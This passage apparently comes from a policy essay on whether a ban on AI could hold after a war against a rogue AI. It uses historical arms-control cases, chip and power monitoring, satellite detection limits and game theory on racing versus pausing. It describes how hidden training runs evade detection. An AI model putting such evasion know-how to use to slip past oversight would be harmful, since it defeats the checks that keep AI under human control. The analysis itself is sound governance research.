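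For AI, the materials are chips, data centres, stored data and the weights of existing models. The skills include designing chips, preparing data and keeping a long training run going. The institutions are companies, university departments, investors and the government offices that buy their products. The meaning, perhaps the easiest part to overlook, is how people see AI. Many now see it as a way to get rich, cure diseases or stay ahead of a rival country. After a war against AI, they might see it roughly as they see nerve gas, and Ritchie thinks such stigma is the strongest kind of change in meaning.

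Ritchie distinguishes between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, people stop making or using a technology, but most of what they would need is still there, so going back can be easy. In strong decline, the materials are gone, the skilled people have died or forgotten their skills, and nobody can readily fit the remaining debris together. Elements of a technology can also lie dormant for a long time or become part of another system, and people can reconnect them more easily because somebody has done it before.

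The American nuclear arsenal declined somewhat through neglect during the 1990s, though nobody had decided to disarm. Senior officials lost interest once the Soviet Union had gone, ambitious officers avoided nuclear careers, and experts left. Critics complained of "erosion by design", and the government then acted to reverse the decline. Neglect can therefore dismantle a great deal, but only while the people in charge don't mind.

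A nuclear arsenal is also part of larger systems, such as civil nuclear power and the armed forces, which preserve some of the skills and materials needed to rebuild it. Ritchie concludes that disarmament would be hardest to reverse if it reached into those systems as well. The systems around AI are much wider. Its chips descend from ones made for video games, its mathematics is taught in ordinary university courses, and banks, hospitals and shops employ people who train small models for routine tasks. Extending AI's decline to these systems would mean dismantling much of modern computing.

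Ritchie accepts that even then, a country determined to rebuild its weapons, whatever the time and cost, would probably manage it. He thinks people can approach irreversibility but never reach it. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists what a country needs for a bomb besides the will to build one, including institutions that can run a very large construction project. These institutions are easy to forget when people picture knowledge as a set of blueprints, but most modern states have them and few would want to give them up.

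### How quickly other teams have caught up

Something like the Nth Country Experiment has happened in AI, except that the participants built a working system and not just a design. In February 2019 the American company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but held back the full version because it feared misuse. Six months later two master's students at Brown University, who said they had no previous experience with language models, trained and released a model of the same size using about $50,000 worth of rented computing.

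Larger models have taken longer to reproduce. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, and Meta released OPT-175B, a model intended to match it, two years later, though some companies had built models of similar size before that. OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, took less time, even though OpenAI did not explain how it had trained the model. OpenAI released an early version in September 2024, and by January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had published R1, which performed about as well on many tests, together with its weights and an account of the method.

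Like the gap between open and closed models, these times come from an active industry, so they are a fair guide to what would happen if a government destroyed one company and left the rest alone, but a poor guide to what people could do forty years after everyone had stopped building AI.

Meta's engineers also published the logbook they kept while training their model, and what it records looks a lot like the tacit knowledge the weapons designers described. Faulty hardware forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in about two months. At other times the training became unstable, and they had to decide how far back to restart it and which settings to change. Publishing the logbook made some of this knowledge explicit, but a reader would still have to learn to tell when a worrying graph shows a real problem.

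The central method fits in a short program. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, has published a program of about 600 lines that defines and trains a model like GPT-2. It depends on much larger software libraries and on other programs written for particular chips, so it would be useless by itself on an unfamiliar machine. But a competent programmer who understood it could write slower replacements for those libraries and programs.

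Losing methods would increase the delay that comes from losing chips. In the earlier formula for that delay, g was the yearly improvement in training methods. If survivors lose the last k years of improvements, they need gᵏ times as much computing power as before. If their own research then improves methods r-fold a year, and their supply of chips stays the same, making up the loss takes an extra

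k × ln(g) / ln(r) years.

Suppose researchers lose ten years of progress in AI methods that had been improving threefold each year, a total factor of about 59,000. At the old pace, they would need another ten years to recover it. A smaller, poorer group that improves its methods by half each year would need about 27 years. But people who know roughly what worked can skip most of the failures, and if that lets them improve their methods sixfold each year, they would need only about six years.

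The second group is slower because it has fewer people and chips, and the third is faster because it has a memory of what succeeded. That memory could be very small. For years researchers disagreed about whether training a much larger network on much more text would produce a much more capable model, and their successors can now learn from one sentence that it does. MacKenzie describes how the British test of 1952 persuaded French officials that a bomb was within their reach, although Britain hadn't told them how to make one.

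### Forgetting under a ban

If people defeat a rogue AI and then ban the technology in an otherwise working society, most of the knowledge will last for a long time. Suppose AI engineers are spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 65 when the ban begins. After twenty years, half are still of working age, though out of practice. After forty, all have reached 65, which fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's guess of two generations. Many AI engineers are actually in their twenties and thirties, so the skill would fade more slowly at first.

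A ban on large training runs also wouldn't stop anyone from teaching statistics, designing chips for other uses or training small models. To make people forget how to build AI, a government would have to forbid much of that, remove papers and code from millions of private computers, and keep doing so after most voters had forgotten the reason for it. A more realistic goal would be for people to lose the skills that only very large projects use, such as keeping 100,000 chips working together for months. Relatively few people have those skills, and they can't easily practise them in secret.

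Surviving models make the knowledge even harder to lose. A student with an already downloaded open model can ask it how training works, or show it a failing program and get a correction. The model partly substitutes for the experienced colleagues that MacKenzie and Spinardi thought rebuilders would lack. Much of what it can teach comes from written sources, so it may be weak on the practical tricks that companies keep to themselves. But a model trained partly by trying tasks and getting feedback may have picked up skills that nobody wrote down. Anyone can copy its weights, and those skills with them, far more easily than a weapons designer could pass on judgement.

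AI could also make human skill easier to lose. If companies let AI systems do most of their research in the years before the disaster, the human staff may no longer know how the newest methods work. Defeating the AI would then remove the systems with the most research experience. People would have to start from methods a few years older that they or their former colleagues had understood well enough to write down.

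### Forgetting after a collapse

Much more could disappear if the fight brought down civilisation. MacAskill expects a society that has fallen back a hundred years or more to lose nearly all of its digital records. Solid-state drives can start to lose data after a few years without power. Hard drives keep data for longer, but after decades of disuse their moving parts may need repair in a specialised workshop before anyone can read the data. A reader would also need a compatible computer, the right software and perhaps permission from a licensing server that no longer exists. If the collapse killed 90% to 99% of people, it would kill most AI researchers too, and those who survived would have to spend their time growing food.

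Some commenters on his draft were less convinced. One argued that the most important ideas would fit into a small book, which is cheap to print and needs no electricity, and that some hard drives would survive a setback of less than a century. Another expected survivors to search very hard for old knowledge, because anyone who knew which inventions would eventually succeed could get rich by pursuing them early. Today's investors would pay a great deal for a damaged library from a civilisation fifty years ahead of theirs.

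The commenters seem to be right about the main ideas. Thousands of printed textbooks already describe how to train neural networks, and only an unusually thorough disaster would destroy every copy. In 2020 the code-sharing site GitHub stored a copy of its public programs, including several for training transformers, on archival film in an Arctic mine. The film is supposed to last for 500 to 1,000 years, though people might forget where it is.

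MacAskill's argument is stronger when applied to making chips. No small book could explain how to build an advanced chip factory, which depends on technicians who learned by working beside other technicians. If chipmaking stopped for several generations, people would probably have to reinvent it in stages, as they did the first time, though they would now know the goal. Until they had done so, the book on training models would be of little practical use. After a long collapse, then, the lost knowledge that keeps the world safe would mostly be about manufacturing, and people would want to recover it for many reasons unrelated to AI.

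Rebuilders wouldn't need to recover the old skills exactly, either. MacKenzie mentions archaeologists who taught themselves to make Palaeolithic stone tools thousands of years after the last person who could have shown them had died. Nobody can be sure that they strike the stone as the original toolmakers did, but this wouldn't matter to someone who, unlike an archaeologist, only wants a sharp edge.

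## Secret rebuilding under a ban

If people can't erase the knowledge of how to build AI, they have to decide not to use it, and governments would probably write that decision into law. Most companies and universities would obey a ban on advanced AI, since they couldn't openly sell or publish what they made by breaking it. But a single secret project could produce a dangerous successor.

Whether somebody evades a ban depends on what they stand to gain, how small a useful project can be, what traces it leaves, and what others do when they find it. The gain affects how many people try. The size of the smallest useful project limits who is able to try, and a smaller project usually leaves fewer traces. Suppose there is a chance a that somebody starts a secret project in a given year, a chance d that others discover it before it finishes, and a chance r that their response then stops it. The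 yearly rebuild hazard from cheating is

a(1 − dr).

If each year there is a 2% chance that someone starts a secret project, and governments discover 90% of projects and stop 90% of those they discover, the chance of a successor AI is 0.38% a year, or about 32% over a century. If governments stop only half of the projects they discover, the chance rises to 1.1% a year and 67% over a century. Good detection therefore helps little if governments don't act on it. The three probabilities also affect each other, because people who expect to be caught and stopped have less reason to start.

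### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. The Soviet Union helped write it, but in 1973 and 1974 its leadership set up an organisation, later called Biopreparat, to develop and make those weapons behind a front of civilian biotechnology.

Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, counted 52 sites under Biopreparat and estimated that civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of them. At its height, Biopreparat probably employed at least 50,000 people, and the Defence Ministry's own germ-weapons sites another 15,000. At least nine sites could each produce hundreds of tons of agent. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the Soviet violation of the ban lasted nearly two decades.

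Part of the Soviet motive was a false belief that the United States still had a germ weapons programme. The United States had given up its germ weapons in 1969, but Davis writes that the Soviet Union didn't believe it would be so foolish. In the late 1960s, American officials had run a deception campaign that falsely implied the United States had a secret programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, whose book is the subject of the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, call the campaign "a horrendous mistake" and think it may have reinforced Soviet suspicions.

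The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Davis recalls that a senior British official still called the threat from germ weapons nebulous that year. Western governments had closed their germ-weapons intelligence desks after the ban and moved or retired the people who understood the subject, so they had few experts left to interpret the outbreak. A ban on AI could cause a similar loss of expertise, since the people best able to recognise a secret AI project are those who used to run AI projects.

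Insiders exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, defected in 1989. A British and American team first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and Kanadjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the organisation, defected the following year. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, which probably did more than exposure to shrink the programme. As late as 1993, the British and American governments believed offensive work was continuing, and were confident enough to challenge the new Russian government about it openly. Some of the Defence Ministry's sites were still closed to Western experts when Davis wrote.

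Informants were valuable but slow to appear. If the two Soviet organisations employed half their peak staff on average between 1973 and 1989, they did about half a million person-years of secret work before Pasechnik defected. A secret AI project with 200 staff lasting five years would involve only 1,000 person-years, so at the Soviet rate the chance of a comparable defection would be about 0.2%. The rate would surely be much higher in a country whose scientists could travel and talk to journalists, but a country breaking the ban might not allow that.

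Iraq also had a secret germ-weapons programme, but there UN inspectors did get in after the 1991 war and visited the main factory, which Iraq claimed made animal feed. Purchase records helped expose the lie, because Iraq had imported far more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used. Iraq admitted the programme in 1995. Having been deceived once, the inspectors found later denials hard to believe, and Davis reported in 1999 that they had no confidence that Iraq had stopped. But responding to suspected cheating can be a disaster when the suspicion is wrong. After the United States and its allies invaded in 2003, American investigators found no germ weapons and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stocks in the early 1990s.

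### A banned gas in the air

CFC-11 is a gas once widely used in refrigeration and insulating foam. It damages the ozone layer, and under a treaty called the Montreal Protocol, governments reported that they had stopped producing it by the start of 2010. But it was cheaper than the legal substitutes, so foam makers still had a reason to use it, and a fairly small chemical plant could make it.

Their difficulty was that the gas escapes and spreads around the world. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and a second network measure it at 13 remote sites in total. The atmosphere destroys roughly 2% of its CFC-11 each year, so if the amount in the air falls by less than that, new emissions must be making up the difference. Some emissions were expected, since old foam and cooling equipment would go on leaking for decades. But these should have dwindled once production stopped,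 and the amount in the air should have fallen faster. By 2013 it was falling more slowly.

Scientists announced the discrepancy in 2018. Global emissions had averaged about 56,000 tonnes a year from 2008 to 2012 and about 70,000 from 2014 to 2018, according to NOAA (2021). To find the source, researchers measured the air at two sites in eastern Asia and used wind records to trace the pollution to its origin. At least 40 to 60% of the increase came from eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*. Nobody has identified the source of the rest, because other regions have too few measuring stations.

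Axios' *Abrupt turnaround* (2021) describes this as the first known substantive violation of the treaty. After an international outcry, China announced new inspections and stricter enforcement. By 2019 global CFC-11 emissions had fallen to about 52,000 tonnes a year, slightly below the level before the violation. In *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021), Park, Western and colleagues think the world avoided any substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery, perhaps because scientists reported the problem in time and Chinese industry and government acted.

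This is about as well as enforcement of a ban can go, and it depended on the government not being the one cheating. China could close some factories without losing much, but Soviet leaders could hardly have investigated Biopreparat for the rest of the world, since it was their own project.

Even in this successful case, about five years passed between the first clear sign of the violation and the public announcement. NOAA estimates that unreported production added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 to the world's stock, much of it probably inside new foam that will leak for years. A five-year delay is tolerable for a gas that does its damage gradually, but a secret AI project might finish in far less time, and the file it produced would remain after the facility was shut down.

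### Germany after each world war

After the First World War, other countries discovered that Germany was rearming in violation of the Treaty of Versailles but did very little about it. The treaty, signed in 1919, limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. Allied inspectors worked in Germany until January 1927 and oversaw the destruction of huge quantities of weapons.

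The German army practised its forbidden skills abroad. In the mid-1920s it opened a secret flying school at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, which trained more than a hundred fighter pilots, and it later helped to run a tank school near Kazan. A design office in the Netherlands kept German submarine engineers in practice by designing boats for other navies. None of this made Germany dangerous at the time, but MacKenzie and Spinardi's point about tacit knowledge suggests why it mattered. A small group that keeps practising can later teach a much larger one. So the smallest useful project under a ban may be one that only preserves the ability to start again.

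In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* revealed Germany's secret military cooperation with the Soviet Union, and a leading politician denounced it in the German parliament. The German government fell, but the Allied inspectors left in January 1927 and the cooperation continued until 1933. Germany also punished people who exposed secret rearmament. In 1931 a court sentenced the editor Carl von Ossietzky to eighteen months in prison because his magazine had exposed secret military aviation.

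By March 1935 Hitler felt safe enough to announce an air force and conscription openly. Britain, France and Italy protested, but three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy up to 35% the size of Britain's and have submarines again. Many British politicians had come to think the old treaty unfair, and few wanted to risk a war to enforce it. In the formula, d was high but r had fallen almost to zero.

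The victors of 1945 went much further, occupying Germany and Japan and governing them for years. Japan adopted a constitution in 1947 that renounced war, and West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Neither country has secretly prepared for another war of conquest, as far as anyone knows.

Disarmament itself didn't last, however. Japan founded its Self-Defense Forces in 1954, and West Germany founded a new army in 1955. The Western victors encouraged both because they wanted help against the Soviet Union. But a political arrangement lasted that gave the two countries little to gain by rearming secretly. The United States protected them, they grew rich through trade, and West Germany's army served under a joint command whose other members could see what it was doing.

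The two periods differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. Germany's defeat was far more complete in 1945 than in 1918, the Soviet threat gave it and its former enemies a shared interest, and foreign troops never entirely left. Still, reducing Germany's motive to rearm probably did more than searching for weapons. That motive would be harder to reduce after a war against AI, because there would be no outside victor to occupy anyone, and the governments enforcing the ban would also be the ones best able to break it.

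### What a secret AI project would give away

A company would struggle to make money from an AI it had to hide, so the most likely cheater is a government, or a group under a government's protection. It could use a secret AI for espionage, hacking or weapons research, and its advantage would be greatest if every rival obeyed the ban. Fresh memories of a war against AI would discourage cheating, since the cheaters might well be the new system's first victims. But a government convinced that its rivals were cheating could repeat the Soviet mistake and cheat too.

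To find a secret AI project, inspectors would have to look for its chips, money, electricity, buildings and people, because it releases nothing like CFC-11 that foreign scientists could measure from thousands of kilometres away. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into three jobs: checking that known chips do nothing forbidden, tracking new chips from the factory to a monitored site, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the first two to remain feasible and the search for hidden chips to fail first.

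Monitoring chips that inspectors already know about looks promising. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a test that uses a power meter outside the chips to detect training hidden among inference (the ordinary running of finished models). It caught most disguised training runs within a day. The strongest evasion method found still escaped detection about one time in seven after a day, but it needed 93% more computing power to reach the same result. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. After a sudden war, they might have to start without that preparation.

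Nuclear inspections also start with what countries declare. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that inspectors regularly check states' accounts of their nuclear material on site, and that some agreements let them inspect certain neighbouring non-nuclear buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes borrowing another nuclear practice, checking building designs, to make sure that data centres have no hidden rooms full of chips.

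New chips are easier to track because the industry has few suppliers. Inspectors could watch a handful of factories and, as a last resort, close them. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for leading AI chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years. Existing controls have worked poorly, however. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip.) The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total.

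Smuggling on this scale shows how badly a control can fail when it covers sales but doesn't track each chip afterwards. It is weaker evidence that a ban with inspectors in both the exporting and importing countries would fail, because China had never agreed to the American rules and had no reason to enforce them. Smuggling also leaves traces, since indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents.

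A secret project would also be expensive. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that under one proposed set of limits, illicitly developing a model on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024, would cost about $441 million. A project using 10²⁶ FLOP would cost several billion dollars. Financial investigators already look for hidden purchases of this size. A large state could hide such sums in its military budget more easily than a criminal group could launder them, and according to the paper, no single tool would stop a determined state.

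A secret project could also be exposed through the people who know about it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends strong incentives for whistleblowers and interviews with researchers and those close to them. Few people know how to run very large training projects, so inspectors could notice if several of them disappeared from public life at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates human sources as highly feasible and estimates that governments could have them ready in under a year. The Soviet case gives reason to doubt that human sources would be enough in a closed country, though a project that needs scarce experts has fewer loyal people to choose from.

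### How large a project could stay hidden

A large data centre is hard to disguise because it uses a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten report on a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts, about the power that 10,000 H100s need, and missed all the smaller ones. The table combines their assessment with the earlier figure of about 10²⁴ FLOP a month for 1,000 H100s.

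| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Chance of finding it from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 130 MW | 5 months | Good, and hiding it is difficult |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 4 years | Fairly good, unless somebody hides it deliberately |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 42 years | Poor |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 420 years | Very poor |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can't rule out a secret project of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if someone hides the site. They warn that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single open study. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but nobody outside them knows how well they would do against a government trying to hide one.

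Searching for secret AI projects remotely could also produce many false alarms. Suppose a country has one secret site among 1,000 lawful buildings with similar electricity use, and a remote test recognises the secret site 95% of the time but wrongly flags 5% of the lawful buildings. The test will flag about 50 lawful buildings, so any flagged building has only about a 2% chance of being the secret site. Inspectors could find out by going inside. Without the right to do so, other governments would have to choose between ignoring dozens of suspicions and acting on ones that are mostly false.

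The number of untraced chips also limits how large a secret project could be. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's about 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That would limit a hidden project to roughly a million chips, though they don't claim that one exists.

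The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. In 2026 it published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to monitor each other's AI chips. *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, reports the group's estimate that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. A government would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the chips that stayed hidden.

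That ten-year estimate wouldn't necessarily apply after a war with a rogue AI. If 1.5% of the 20.2 million chips (about 300,000) stayed hidden and each matched an H100, they could perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in under two months. Plan A's estimate is longer because it concerns systems far more capable than today's. Training a system that needed a hundred times as much computing power would take the same chips about 14 years. So the time a hidden project needs depends heavily on how much computing power the defeated AI took to train. If people lost control of a fairly modest system, a small hidden stock could be enough to make another one quickly.

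Governments would also have to act on a discovery before the project finished. A project with 100,000 chips might finish in five months, and governments could spend longer than that arguing about the evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis covers detection but not what should happen next.

### As the traces shrink

The table describes a single point in time. As training methods improve, a project needs fewer chips, less electricity and less money, so it gets harder to find. If the computing power required falls by two-thirds each year, a project moves down one row of the table about every two years. More efficient chips would speed this up for anyone who could get them. The work a chip does per watt has been growing about 1.6-fold a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

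Alexander writes that once a dangerous AI needs only hardware that a university can afford, agreements that don't rely on trust become impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers. Governments might also settle for banning only what they can check. According to War on the Rocks, the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive inspections to police. A similar compromise on AI could ban giant data centres but allow smaller ones, even as the smaller ones became more useful.

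People who are more confident in a ban reply that the most advanced projects have remained enormous. Better methods reduce the computing power needed for old abilities, but the leading companies have used what this frees up to build more capable systems. A secret project with 1,000 chips would therefore be far behind a lawful one with a million. This argument is good if lawful developers are still working and can use their better systems for defence. It is much weaker under a complete ban, because the secret project would have no lawful competitor and would only have to match a system that has already proved dangerous.

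The narrow supply of chips is a stronger reason for confidence. If inspectors track every new chip, a secret project can't replace the ones that fail. Suppose half of its chips fail within about seven years, roughly the rate in Meta's Llama 3 training run. If methods improved threefold a year, the losses would hardly matter, because the computing power needed would fall about 2,000-fold in that time. But if a halt to research slowed the improvement to 1.1-fold a year, the computing power needed would fall only by about half, matching the loss of chips, and the project would get no closer to its goal. If the chips lasted longer, methods would have to improve even more slowly to keep the project from getting closer.

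## Why societies openly return to what they gave up

A government that wants a forbidden technology back can repeal its own law, give notice and leave a treaty, or let a temporary halt expire, and then build openly. Even if inspectors caught every secret project, a small but constant yearly chance of repeal would eventually end the ban.

Societies sometimes return to what they gave up because a rival stands to gain from their restraint, because people want the benefits they are missing, or because few are left who remember why it was given up.

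### When a halt is in each country's own interest

A common argument against any ban on advanced AI is that each country does better by continuing to develop it, whatever the others do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that this is true only under some conditions. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms people at almost everything).

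The game has two countries, and each chooses to race or to pause. A country that races moves faster, but if it wins there is a 15% chance that its AI escapes control and ruins both countries. A country that pauses takes every precaution, so its AI is always safe. If the winner's AI stays under control, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so if W is 1 the loser gets nothing. If the AI escapes control, each country gets 1 − C. C can be more than 1, because extinction is worse than coming second.

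Two equally capable countries that make the same choice each have a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its odds of winning are multiplied by e^(0.15/σ), where σ stands for uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. In the paper's first case σ is 0.1, which gives the racer an 82% chance. A country's expected payoff is then

(chance of winning) × [s − (1 − s)C] + (chance of losing) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C],

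where s is the chance that its own AI would be safe, and r is the chance that its rival's would be. Both are 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

Suppose W and C are both 1, so losing control is as bad as a safe win is good. A country that races while its rival pauses gets 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or 0.57. The other payoffs follow in the same way.

| Payoff to a country when C = 1 | Rival pauses | Rival races |
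|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| It races | 0.57 | 0.28 |

Racing scores higher in both columns, so both countries race and get 0.28, although each would have got 0.50 if both had paused. In the next case, both countries think losing control would be three times as bad.

| Payoff to a country when C = 3 | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| It races | 0.33 | −0.03 |

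A country now does best by pausing if its rival pauses and by racing if its rival races. A joint halt can therefore hold without enforcement, but only if each country believes the other will keep to it, which is why Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust. For equal rivals, Trust begins when C passes about 1.6. C must exceed about 8.9 before a country prefers to pause even when its rival is racing.

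Unequal rivals have more trouble keeping to a joint halt. With a modest lead (0.1 on the paper's scale), the stronger country would keep to one once C passed 0.4, but the weaker one would do so only once C passed 2.8, because it has more to gain from cutting corners. With a lead of 0.3, the stronger country would rather pause whatever happens, while the weaker one would keep racing until C reached about 3.9. After a war against AI, the country most tempted to restart might therefore be the one that had lost the most. A halt is easier to keep when winning brings less of an advantage. If the loser could expect 30% of the winner's benefits, the threshold for equal rivals would fall from 1.6 to 0.8.

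People who had just fought a rogue AI would probably also think the next one had more than a 15% chance of escaping. If they put the chance at 50%, the same formula makes a joint halt stable even when C is zero. Oddly, C would then have to be about 73, up from 8.9, for a country to keep pausing while a rival races. This is because the model assumes that taking more risk gives a country more speed, so a pausing country would have almost no chance of winning. I would not put much weight on the exact figure, but shared fear plausibly helps keep a halt going and does much less to save it once a rival has left.

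In the game, one of the two countries still wins safely after a "pause", so the game fits a halt that lasts until developers have reliable methods better than it fits a permanent ban. Roussel and colleagues also note that their countries choose only once and act as single minds, while real governments have elections to win. Leaders also act on the C they believe in, not the true one. As evidence that this belief is growing, the paper cites open letters, opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. That is fairly weak evidence, since governments can found institutes without slowing AI development, and on his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked the American executive order on AI safety that the paper cites.

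### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 without a treaty or inspectors, so their moratorium is a reasonable test of whether a halt can last on trust. They had exploded 231 bombs in the atmosphere since 1953, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), and people around the world had come to fear the fallout. The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it was stopping. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the others did, with talks on a permanent ban to begin on 31 October. All three countries rushed to finish some last tests before that date.

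The talks soon got stuck on how to tell an underground test from an earthquake, and on how many inspectors the Soviet Union would admit. The halt still lasted past its first deadline. In 1959 the United States and Britain extended it by two months, and the Soviet Union said it would not test again until somebody else did, as Time reported. Each side refrained from testing as long as the other did, much as in the second table.

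Military leaders on both sides kept pressing for more tests. The Soviet Union was the first to decide to resume testing, and announced its decision on 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The White House (1961) called the crisis a pretext and said that the United States now had to decide what its own interests required. The United States tested underground within about two weeks and in the atmosphere the following spring. Burr and Montford count more than 200 tests by the two sides in 1961 and 1962, nearly as many as the three powers had carried out in the atmosphere in the previous six years.

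The weapons laboratories had stayed open throughout the halt in testing, so the Soviet Union could explode the largest bomb in history only two months after announcing that it would resume. Britain also resumed testing, in partnership with the United States, though it did not want to. Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, finds great reluctance in London and no strong lobbying from the armed forces or the atomic scientists.

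The moratorium fits the game fairly well, but it is a mild case because one more test would not have destroyed the country that carried it out. C was therefore low, and in the game restraint is fragile when C is low. A government that expected a new AI to kill its own citizens would have a much stronger reason to hold back. The 1963 treaty supports this a little. The three powers moved their testing underground and have kept to the treaty's ban on tests in the atmosphere, which spread the fallout people feared.

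### Leaving the landmine treaty

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to make, keep, use or pass on anti-personnel mines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left it on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), no other humanitarian disarmament treaty has had as many departures.

All five countries left the mine-ban treaty openly, giving six months' notice and explaining their reasons. The Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025) said that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their armies needed "flexibility and freedom of choice." Russia had never joined the treaty. According to UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*, Polish member of parliament Joanna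 Kluzik-Rostkowska argued that any war would bring mines to Polish soil, and that the only question was whether they would all be Russian.

Poland finished destroying its stockpile of antipersonnel mines in 2016, according to The Independent's *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines*. It later planned to buy almost 15 million new ones from Polish manufacturers, starting in 2026, and Finland intended to begin making a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Mines are cheap and simple to make, so destroying them did little to delay governments that later changed their minds, but the advanced chips used for AI would take far longer to replace.

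The treaty bars countries from withdrawing during a war, when they are most tempted to leave. Ukraine, which was at war, instead announced that it was suspending the treaty. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension and asked Ukraine to keep talking to them. Ukraine has continued to use and produce mines.

Most members have stayed in the mine ban treaty, which still binds 162 countries, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined recently, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). But few members share a border with Russia, so their staying is weak evidence of what they would do under the same pressure. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes this partly to new use and production. The five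 governments that left knew what mines do to civilians but decided that an invasion would be worse.

Nobody can choose where a rogue AI does its damage, as an army can with a minefield. That should make a ban on AI easier to keep than a ban on landmines, if governments expect the next AI to go rogue. But a government that restarts AI development will presumably believe that its own system will not go rogue.

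A new government can also reverse its predecessor's policy. The United States never joined the treaty, but Abramson describes how President Clinton championed the idea of a treaty, President Biden restricted American mines in 2022 and then sent some to Ukraine in 2024, and the Trump administration lifted the restrictions in December 2025. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use the term "type shift problem" for cases where rivals may believe a government's promise but doubt that its successors will feel the same way. The promise they discuss is that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. Rivals would have the same doubt about a promise never to build such AI, which would have to outlast many more governments.

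### The benefits people are missing

Even a society without a rival loses something by banning a technology, and the loss does not shrink as the danger recedes. In 2011 researchers in Rotterdam and Wisconsin revealed that they had altered bird flu viruses to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They hoped to learn which natural mutations to watch for. Critics feared an altered virus might escape and start a pandemic. In October 2014, after a string of accidents at its own laboratories, the American government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals.

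The pause halted 21 projects at first, but the National Institutes of Health, which paid for most of the work, made exceptions for ten of them. In December 2017, after three years, the government lifted the pause and set up a panel to review risky proposals one by one. Francis Collins, who ran the institutes, said the research helped scientists prepare for viruses that were evolving anyway. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thought such experiments had done almost nothing to prepare for a pandemic and risked causing one.

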